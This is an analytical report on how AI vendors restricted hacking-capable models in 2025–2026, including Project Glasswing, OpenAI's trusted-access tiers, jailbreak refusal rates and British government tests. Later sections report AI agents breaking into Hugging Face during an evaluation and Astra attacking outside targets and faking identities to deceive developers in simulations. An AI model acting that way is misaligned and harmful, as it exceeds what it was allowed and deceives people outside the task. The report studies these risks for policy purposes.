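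These reports, like OpenAI's count of the people it had stopped from misusing GPT-3, show that vendors interrupt some misuse, but not what share of the harm they prevent. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. If these were all the abusive accounts it found, a detection rate of 90% would mean it missed about 92 others, while a rate of 10% would mean it missed nearly 7,500. A rise in bans could mean either more abuse or better detection.

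Displacement, when banned users move to another account, vendor or open-weight model, is just as hard to measure. How much displacement matters depends on what the vendor took away. A spy who loses Claude may have to use a model several months behind. Somebody who wants fake nudes has other tools, and Marsh found in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X went well beyond Grok. But Grok's ease of use and instant audience were unusual, so some of its users probably did not look for a replacement.

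The vendor also decides what to look for, whom to ban and which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The only misuse it reported of its strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class, was one case of distillation. Good safeguards may explain this, but so could tighter access or undetected misuse. Counting banned accounts also gives equal weight to a clumsy beginner and a state agency, although the harm a ban prevents may range from none to enormous.

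Outside researchers produced the best figures in either case. Grok's posts were public, so the researchers could take a random sample and estimate the share that was abusive. Nobody outside Anthropic can sample conversations with Claude, and publishing them would violate the privacy of ordinary users.

Regulators or independent testers could estimate how much misuse a vendor misses by running mock attacks. They could run 50 harmless imitations of known misuse through ordinary accounts, without telling the vendor's monitoring staff which accounts they were using. If the staff caught 30, that would suggest a detection rate of 60 per cent, so 832 bans would imply roughly 550 missed accounts. The true number would be higher if real attackers hid better than the testers. In February 2026, Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok using a related method, with accounts and devices that its own researchers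 controlled. Measuring displacement would take more cooperation, because vendors would have to compare records of the people they had banned.

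## Claude Mythos Preview: a head start for selected defenders

In 2025, Anthropic caught spies only after they had used Claude to break into networks. To keep attackers away from a more dangerous model from the start, it said in April 2026 that it did not plan to release its newly announced Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The general-purpose model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

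OpenAI's partners had mostly studied GPT-2, but Glasswing's members had specific flaws to fix. This makes it possible to roughly count what they did with their head start.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), rated Mythos Preview above nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also admitted that it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous output, and it planned to develop them on a weaker model first.

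Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

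An attacker who has found a flaw must still write code that exploits it, and Mythos Preview was far better at this than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

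Outside tests support the general picture. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Willison, an independent software developer, checked the OpenBSD example and found that the project had published a fix on 25 March and that the surrounding code was about 27 years old.

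Willison conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was justified this time. Researchers had suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity this way in 2019. Anthropic could answer that suspicion better than OpenAI could, because it could point to working attacks on software people use every day.

### From 50 partners to an application form

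The announcement named 11 partners besides Anthropic. Three sell cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three make hardware (Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom), and three work in networking or security (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

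Access then widened in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic's selection; defensive work only |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| 21 August | Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws | Access to Mythos 5, the successor model, through that product |
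| 6 October | Qualifying security professionals | Application for one of three trusted access tiers |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations added in June included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which the original group had largely lacked. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

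By October, Anthropic was absorbing Glasswing into a broader system with three tiers, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The tiers offer the company's strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks on security work. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. Users outside the three tiers get models whose safeguards block most security work.

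News outlets have reported that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. Adding members creates more places where this could happen, although Anthropic's security requirements for the June group should have reduced that risk.

### What a head start is worth

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models the decision as a contest between a bank and an attacker, who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one that remains. Policymakers can give the bank a defensive window, and can also make it liable for some or all of the harm from a breach.

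Liability gives the bank a reason to use the time the window provides, but more liability is not always better. A bank that faces the full cost of a breach will spend heavily on repairs, and an attacker who expects this will hurry to strike before the bank finishes them. The extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window reduces this problem because liability can push the bank to make more repairs while the attacker is locked out. For a system with little initial exposure, a long enough window makes full liability the best policy.

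Whether to release the model immediately, in stages or not at all depends largely on the value of wider access. Immediate release is best if many people would benefit and repairs made during a delay would prevent little harm. Staged access is best if those repairs would prevent enough harm to outweigh the benefits lost during the delay. Withholding the model makes sense if the expected harm would outweigh the benefits even after a delay for repairs. Gans also finds that if AI makes both attackers and defenders better at searching for flaws, staged access becomes the right choice in more cases, but the best delay is not necessarily longer.

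These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gans. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and each independently gives an attacker a 5 per cent chance of breaking in. The chance that none of them lets the attacker in is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the risk of a breach is about 64 per cent. If the defender has eight weeks with the model before the attacker gets it, and finds 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each week, it finds about 11.4 flaws in total.

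| Illustration | Flaws left | Risk of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No head start | 20 | 64% |
| Eight weeks, every flaw found is repaired | 8.6 | 36% |
| Eight weeks, half the flaws found are repaired | 14.3 | 52% |

Repairing 57 per cent of the flaws reduces the risk by only 44 per cent, because one remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker. If the defender repairs only half of what it finds, the risk falls by 12 percentage points instead of 28. A defender that cannot keep up with repairs therefore gains little from a better search tool.

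Another theoretical paper, *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), explains why giving both sides the same model at the same time tends to favour attackers. A defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker only has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, so the same AI speeds up the attacker's whole process more. Giving defenders early access was the developer's best strategy in 80 to 95 per cent of the paper's simulated cases. But the inputs were estimates from language models, so these percentages are weak evidence about real releases.

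Gans's bank also repairs flaws successfully, but patches written by an AI model can fail. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested one AI agent that repaired code against another that attacked it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. On 20 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 but repaired only 11. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 14 and repaired 14.

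The same agents continued from round to round, so the 115 defeats are not independent failures. Human engineers would also catch some bad patches. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that defenders can clear a backlog of flaws just by asking the model to fix them.

### Ten thousand flaws, far fewer patches

On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and Palo Alto Networks issued a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

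Mozilla's fixes are the best evidence that partners used the head start well. But Anthropic chose which successes to mention and gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws anyone had independently confirmed or repaired.

More detailed figures exist for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms reproduced a sample of the flaws it found and checked their severity, and the confirmed flaws went to the projects' maintainers, who are often unpaid. Anthropic (2026) now publishes the counts on a dashboard.

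| Open-source flaws | 22 May, rated high or critical | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the May figures cover only serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, while the November figures include minor ones and findings by other Claude models. In both months, some reports went to maintainers without human review. Reviewers confirmed the high or critical rating for only 1,094 of the 1,752 flaws they had reviewed by May.

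Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the reported flaws in the May column and 12 per cent in the November one. Anthropic said in May that the obstacle had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. The same day, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its Glasswing programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

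Anthropic had offered other explanations for the low number in May. Maintainers still had most of the usual 90 days before publication, and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. The first explanation was weaker by November, though many of the reports were still recent. Some fixes probably still go unannounced, so 629 may be an undercount. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it. Lee's attacks on Firefox exploited the delay between release and installation.

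In the earlier illustration, a defender that found 11.4 flaws but repaired only 12 per cent of them would still have 18.6 flaws, and the risk of a breach would fall only from 64 to 61 per cent. This would underestimate Glasswing as a whole, because companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can. But it does show that a head start achieves little when defenders don't have time to make repairs.

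### How critics count the results

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, is much harsher. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He called this "a staggering failure" compared with 37,966 candidates.

The ledger and the dashboard seem to label the same flaws differently. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown, in which 4,866 findings had gone to maintainers and another 217 had been fixed. These add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total for reported flaws, so the ledger probably lists about 400 patched flaws as merely disclosed. Dividing fixes by all candidates is also misleading, because maintainers cannot patch flaws that Anthropic has not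 yet reported to them. Even using the dashboard's higher count of fixes and dividing only by reported flaws, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of the reviewed findings were real, given the large number of duplicates and withdrawn findings. Part of the answer is that Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The percentage measures how often Claude was right about the code rather than how often its reports were useful.

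Reports that skip human review can be much worse. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner, launched in October, sends findings directly to maintainers who sign up. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted, he rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not finished assessing nine. Curl is only one project, but its results show that automated scanning can move the bottleneck from Anthropic's reviewers to maintainers.

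VulnCheck identified 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws most useful to attackers in time. The low number therefore doesn't show whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary, and the same was true when OpenAI found no misuse of GPT-2.

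More money for repairs might have achieved more than wider access to the model. Glasswing's launch budget offered up to 25 times as much in credits as in donations to open-source groups. Business customers used Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a model already on general release, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these customers were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Those flaws may have been easier, but the comparison suggests that paid engineers mattered at least as much as the strongest model. Anthropic later moved in this direction when it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

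### Could other models have found the same flaws?

The Schneier on Security essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If attackers could already find these flaws with public models, keeping Mythos Preview from them prevented much less harm.

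Schneier and Lie do not describe how Aisle designed its tests, which matters a lot because once Anthropic has published a flaw, a tester knows which project and often which few lines of code to look at. A model that can recognise the flaw in those lines might not have found it among millions of others.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, only one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model that flags that function looks excellent if the tester shows it nothing else. But if it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound functions, searching the whole program produces about 200 false alarms for one real discovery, and someone has to check them all. Schneier and Lie themselves mention research in which similar models caught nearly every real bug but also reported convincing, non-existent flaws in already patched code.

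A fair test would give each model the same complete programs and budget, with no hint about where to look. It would also include patched versions of the programs, count false alarms and require a working exploit. Anthropic's evidence should meet the same standard. Schneier and Lie complained in April that the company had published impressive examples without the false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output. The later dashboard partly addresses their complaint, but it covers only the findings that people chose to review and combines Mythos Preview's results with those of weaker models.

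Other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview's lead was smaller in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer whom Willison quotes, was seeing a wave of good AI-written reports before the launch. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were less able to exploit them. The Firefox test, with 181 exploits against two, shows the same difference. This makes the restriction easier to justify, since an attacker needs an exploit but a defender can often repair a flaw without one.

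Experts disagree about the size of the lead. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), an economic study of Glasswing, cites independent evaluations in which Mythos Preview beat the strongest public American and Chinese models by a wide margin. AISI's first results favour the second view, at least for complete attacks. The lead did not last long, though, as CX Today notes that AISI later found similar performance in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

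By the autumn, Anthropic was seeing more cases in which different people or models found the same flaw. In November it therefore shortened the time maintainers have before it publishes a flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Keeping a flaw secret for three months protects users less if someone else is likely to discover it within weeks.

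The new deadlines put more pressure on software maintainers, who were already the bottleneck. A public deadline may force a neglectful company to act, but it doesn't give overworked volunteers more time to fix flaws. Anthropic promises to include a suggested patch where possible and to allow more time for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Some serious flaws had already passed the old 90-day deadline without publication, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

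Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By Lambert's comparison, an open-weight equivalent, GLM-5.3, arrived only two months after that forecast. The selected defenders therefore had a head start, but it was short and could not benefit all of the hundreds of thousands of organisations that Anthropic thought would eventually need such tools.

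### Who chose the defenders

All 11 named partners were headquartered in the United States, and most were among the world's largest technology companies. Schneier and Lie objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that people with no say in the decision would suffer the consequences if it made a mistake.

The technical argument for starting with such companies is good, and Schneier and Lie accept part of it. A single fix by Apple, Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect a huge number of users. These organisations also have engineers who can act on the findings, and a small group is easier to monitor than thousands of researchers.

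The same choice leaves gaps in specialised fields. Schneier and Lie expected Mythos to do best on widely used software that resembles its training data, and worse on medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness. Schneier and Lie wanted academics and specialists to have access so that they could do the same for defenders. This would have increased the risk of leaks, but a controlled programme for a few hundred experts would still have been much more limited than a public release. The June expansion into power, water and healthcare suggests that Anthropic also saw the gap.

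JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Within a week of the launch, Reuters reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve had warned bank chiefs about the risks from Anthropic's model. Banks outside the programme could not use the model to test their own systems. CX Today notes that financial institutions in Britain and elsewhere without access to Mythos could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. The availability of this partial substitute weakens the claim that Anthropic alone decided who could defend themselves.

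European bodies were slow to get access, given that the head start lasted perhaps four months. Britain's AISI tested the model early, but as an evaluator. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and NATO had received access. A week later, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) reported that the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly.

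Anthropic's main answer was that it chose organisations by the damage an attack on them could cause. It said many of the June members maintained software relied on around the world, and that it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach much further. The criterion is reasonable, but outsiders could not check how Anthropic applied it without a full list of members and rejected applicants. In the launch announcement, Anthropic also gave a political reason for involving the US government, arguing that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A European agency might reasonably conclude that potential damage was not the only consideration.

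Anthropic also stood to gain commercially. The credits introduced large customers to a model they would later have to pay for, and the publicity helped sell its security products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all named partners, offered participants access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. This does not show that Anthropic chose partners for their commercial value, but the programme clearly gave it platform control. If companies lost business because a favoured rival could secure its products first, that would be a sign of entrenchment.

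Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism, without giving attackers the model, by publishing its selection criteria, its reasons for refusals and regular figures on repairs. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits and compulsory reporting of overall results. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best suited to run this work. Six months later, security teams that wanted access still had to apply to Anthropic.

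## OpenAI and Google in 2026: verified users and short delays

Anthropic picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview itself. Two months earlier, in February 2026, OpenAI had begun letting security workers apply for models that refused fewer requests, approving applicants largely by verifying their identities. In the autumn, OpenAI and Google both restricted new models. OpenAI withheld only the most dangerous functions of GPT-6 Astra from the public, while Google held back all of Gemini 4 Carbon for 13 days.

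### Checking the person as well as the request

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" is hard to filter. A programmer who wants to repair the code and an intruder who has stolen it would type the same words, so a filter can't stop the intruder without also blocking the programmer. OpenAI therefore decided to find out more about the user. It still trained its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing passwords, and ran automatic monitors for suspicious activity.

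According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could ask an OpenAI representative to approve a whole team. Researchers who wanted the most permissive models had to apply to an invitation-only tier. OpenAI still banned approved users from creating malware, stealing data or testing systems without permission.

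On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI began expanding its own trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks, and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin objected to anyone "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

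At the highest level of access, though, the two companies' programmes looked alike. The April expansion introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's main model that refuses fewer requests and can analyse software without its source code. OpenAI gave it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had joined the wider programme. Seven of the 17 are banks, and five of the 17 were also among Glasswing's 11 named partners. The main difference was that people such as independent consultants could at least start an application to OpenAI online.

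OpenAI was also less restrictive with its general models, releasing GPT-5.5 in late April. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model completed AISI's 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had managed three, too small a difference to show which model is better at the attack. OpenAI was therefore offering ordinary customers a model about as good at this attack as the one Anthropic was keeping from the public, and relying on safeguards to block dangerous uses. Comparing the misuse that followed each release would help show whether Anthropic needed to be so strict.

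### What each tier permits

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asks for code that exploits the flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but still refuses to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, will do that, although OpenAI's demonstration used a test service.

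The middle level is riskier than it may sound, because the user can copy a working exploit the model has written and run it elsewhere without the model's help. The model's refusal to attack a live site would stop an unskilled user but not a competent criminal who had passed the identity check. This risk matters less for a well-known flaw, because other people may already have published exploits for it.

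By August, OpenAI's access programme was called Daybreak and had two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered a set of advanced hacking requests.

| Access | Model and safeguards | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding filters | 2.0% |
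| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes the filters around the model but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. The requests were for tasks such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. Daybreak Blue is meant for more routine jobs, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, which the filters can block by mistake. The test is therefore a poor measure of how useful Daybreak Blue is, but it shows that most of the added risk comes with Daybreak Red.

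In one of OpenAI's examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request to write a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Both professional security testers and criminals who steal accounts write such tools.

OpenAI controls access to both tiers through identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal statements from the user. From 1 September it also required individual members to log in with hardware security keys, which are small physical devices. These devices make it harder to take over a verified account, but not necessarily to steal an API key, as criminals did in one of Anthropic's cases.

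By early September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Anthropic's Glasswing had roughly 200 members after its June expansion. The counts are not directly comparable, since one organisation may have several workspaces and OpenAI's figure does not separate Blue from Red. Still, verification let OpenAI admit far more organisations than Anthropic had selected by then.

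### Customers whose work OpenAI cannot see

Vendors use identity checks to establish who opened an account and monitoring to see what that person does afterwards. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their requests. Others reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the final user is or what they want. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the permissive models in both situations. The Next Web reported that users in the highest tier might have to give up zero data retention.

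The rule has a good safety reason, because an attacker who gets through the identity check is much more dangerous if nobody can review the account later. But it burdens defenders who handle the most sensitive material. A hospital investigating a break-in may need to show the model confidential records, and a software company may not want an outsider to hold a list of its unfixed flaws. Keeping the logs on the customer's own systems and letting an independent auditor inspect them after an alert would be less intrusive, though OpenAI would then notice misuse more slowly.

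### How many attackers get through

OpenAI's announcements give no error rates for its checks, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, of whom 100 are attackers and 9,900 are defenders. If the check stops 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the defenders, it would admit 10 attackers and refuse 495 defenders.

Only about one in 940 of the people admitted is an attacker. But about 85 per cent of those refused are honest, because honest applicants were so much more numerous to begin with. The vendor could choose a different balance:

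| Illustration | Attackers admitted | Defenders left out |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 |
| Check described above | 10 | 495 |
| Stricter check: stops 98%, wrongly rejects 20% | 2 | 1,980 |
| Invitations to 200 well-known defenders | Probably 0 | 9,700 |

The best choice depends on how much damage one attacker could do. Ten attackers who get help exploiting published flaws may add little to existing crime, but the same ten could do enormous damage with a model that can break into well-defended networks. OpenAI's combination of easy verification for a lower tier and stricter selection for a higher one therefore makes sense.

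A real identity check might stop far fewer than 90 per cent of attackers, because a genuine passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do. The spies who used Claude in 2025 claimed to work for security firms, and a government could set up a real firm with real employees. The attackers who pass are also likely to be more capable than those who fail. Monitoring can catch some of them, but only after they have used the model.

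Invitation-only access can still let outsiders in, because the vendor may know an invited organisation well without knowing every employee or supplier. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor. Invitation also favours defenders who are already prominent. A volunteer who maintains an obscure but essential piece of software might easily pass an identity check but never receive an invitation.

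### An attack without a customer

None of these checks would have prevented OpenAI's most serious hacking incident of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models turn known flaws into working attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that the agents created a message board and posted information there about flaws they had found, which helped them break in.

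OpenAI was running the agents itself, for a legitimate purpose, when they carried out the attack, so there was no suspicious applicant to reject. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the company learned of the break-in a week after it happened. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. A model can therefore cause harm even when it is kept from the public, because its developer still has to test it.

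OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the company had stronger safeguards on its customers' use of the models than on its own. It paused some training for two weeks, isolated its test systems more thoroughly and added monitoring of what agents do. These measures address the cause of the incident, which trusted access could not have addressed.

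### Releasing GPT-6 Astra without its strongest functions

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in the company's internal safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

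OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it escaped from a protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

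OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. It spent some of that time securing its own systems after the Hugging Face break-in, and some strengthening and testing the safeguards for customers. OpenAI used this delay to change the product, whereas with GPT-2 it had mostly waited for other people to study the model.

OpenAI first gave the advanced hacking functions to a small group of "alpha testers". Forlini reports that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was satisfied with the model's behaviour. In April the company had rejected deciding centrally who could defend themselves, but it restricted access to its most dangerous model much as Anthropic did. A small first group is easier to justify for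 a model rated Critical, but OpenAI could have published the criteria for joining it.

Everyone else had a short wait. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on 3 September, two days after the company described its plan. The public could use Astra for writing, research and ordinary programming, but safeguards blocked the most dangerous hacking work.

This arrangement limits ordinary users much less than a complete restriction like the one on Mythos Preview, but it depends much more on the safeguards. Anyone with an Astra account can try to jailbreak the model into doing what the alpha testers are allowed to use it for, while people without access to Mythos Preview can't make such an attempt.

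### What a 91.5 per cent refusal rate means

On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell by about four-fifths. That is a large improvement, but the tests do not measure how likely a real attacker is to succeed.

One reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse the same request every time, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and may find a method that works repeatedly. Account monitoring also makes repeated attempts riskier, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk.

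The test can include only jailbreaks that OpenAI knows about or can generate, and the average gives a minor slip the same weight as a complete exploit. A model that refused every request would score 100 per cent, so the result needs a second figure for how often Astra wrongly refuses legitimate security work. However, the score appears to measure only the model's own refusals, and separate filters and monitoring might stop many of the remaining 8.5 per cent.

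Independent testers could measure the whole system by giving skilled attackers ordinary accounts, a fixed budget and several weeks. They would record how long the attackers took to get useful help and how quickly OpenAI noticed them.

### The British tests

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) describes an attack by the models, with their safeguards off, on a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike AISI's earlier network, Zero Energy had no deliberate route for an attacker to find. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

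| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI agreed that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

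The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Zero Energy is also only one network, so the perfect score does not mean that the models could break into every company's network.

Because the test was run with the safeguards off, it shows what OpenAI's restrictions have to hold back, but not whether they work. Successful attacks cost no more than a few hundred dollars each on average, so a lack of money or expert staff would no longer stop many criminals who got the same access. Both the 8.5 per cent of failed refusals and any attackers admitted to Daybreak are therefore more worrying than they would have been with GPT-5.6 Sol.

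AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also examined what Astra might do without a malicious user. AISI told the model only to complete a hacking test, as OpenAI had done before the Hugging Face break-in. Every action was simulated, and AISI turned off the filters meant to block such behaviour. Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, and it sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers.

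OpenAI's own test, which used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets nearby, had given a more reassuring result. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The two tests used different situations, so both results may be accurate. Together they suggest that training a model to avoid one kind of unauthorised attack does not reliably prevent others. Verifying customers' identities offers little protection against this, because an honest defender's agent might attack somebody else.

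### Gemini 4 Carbon and the value of two weeks

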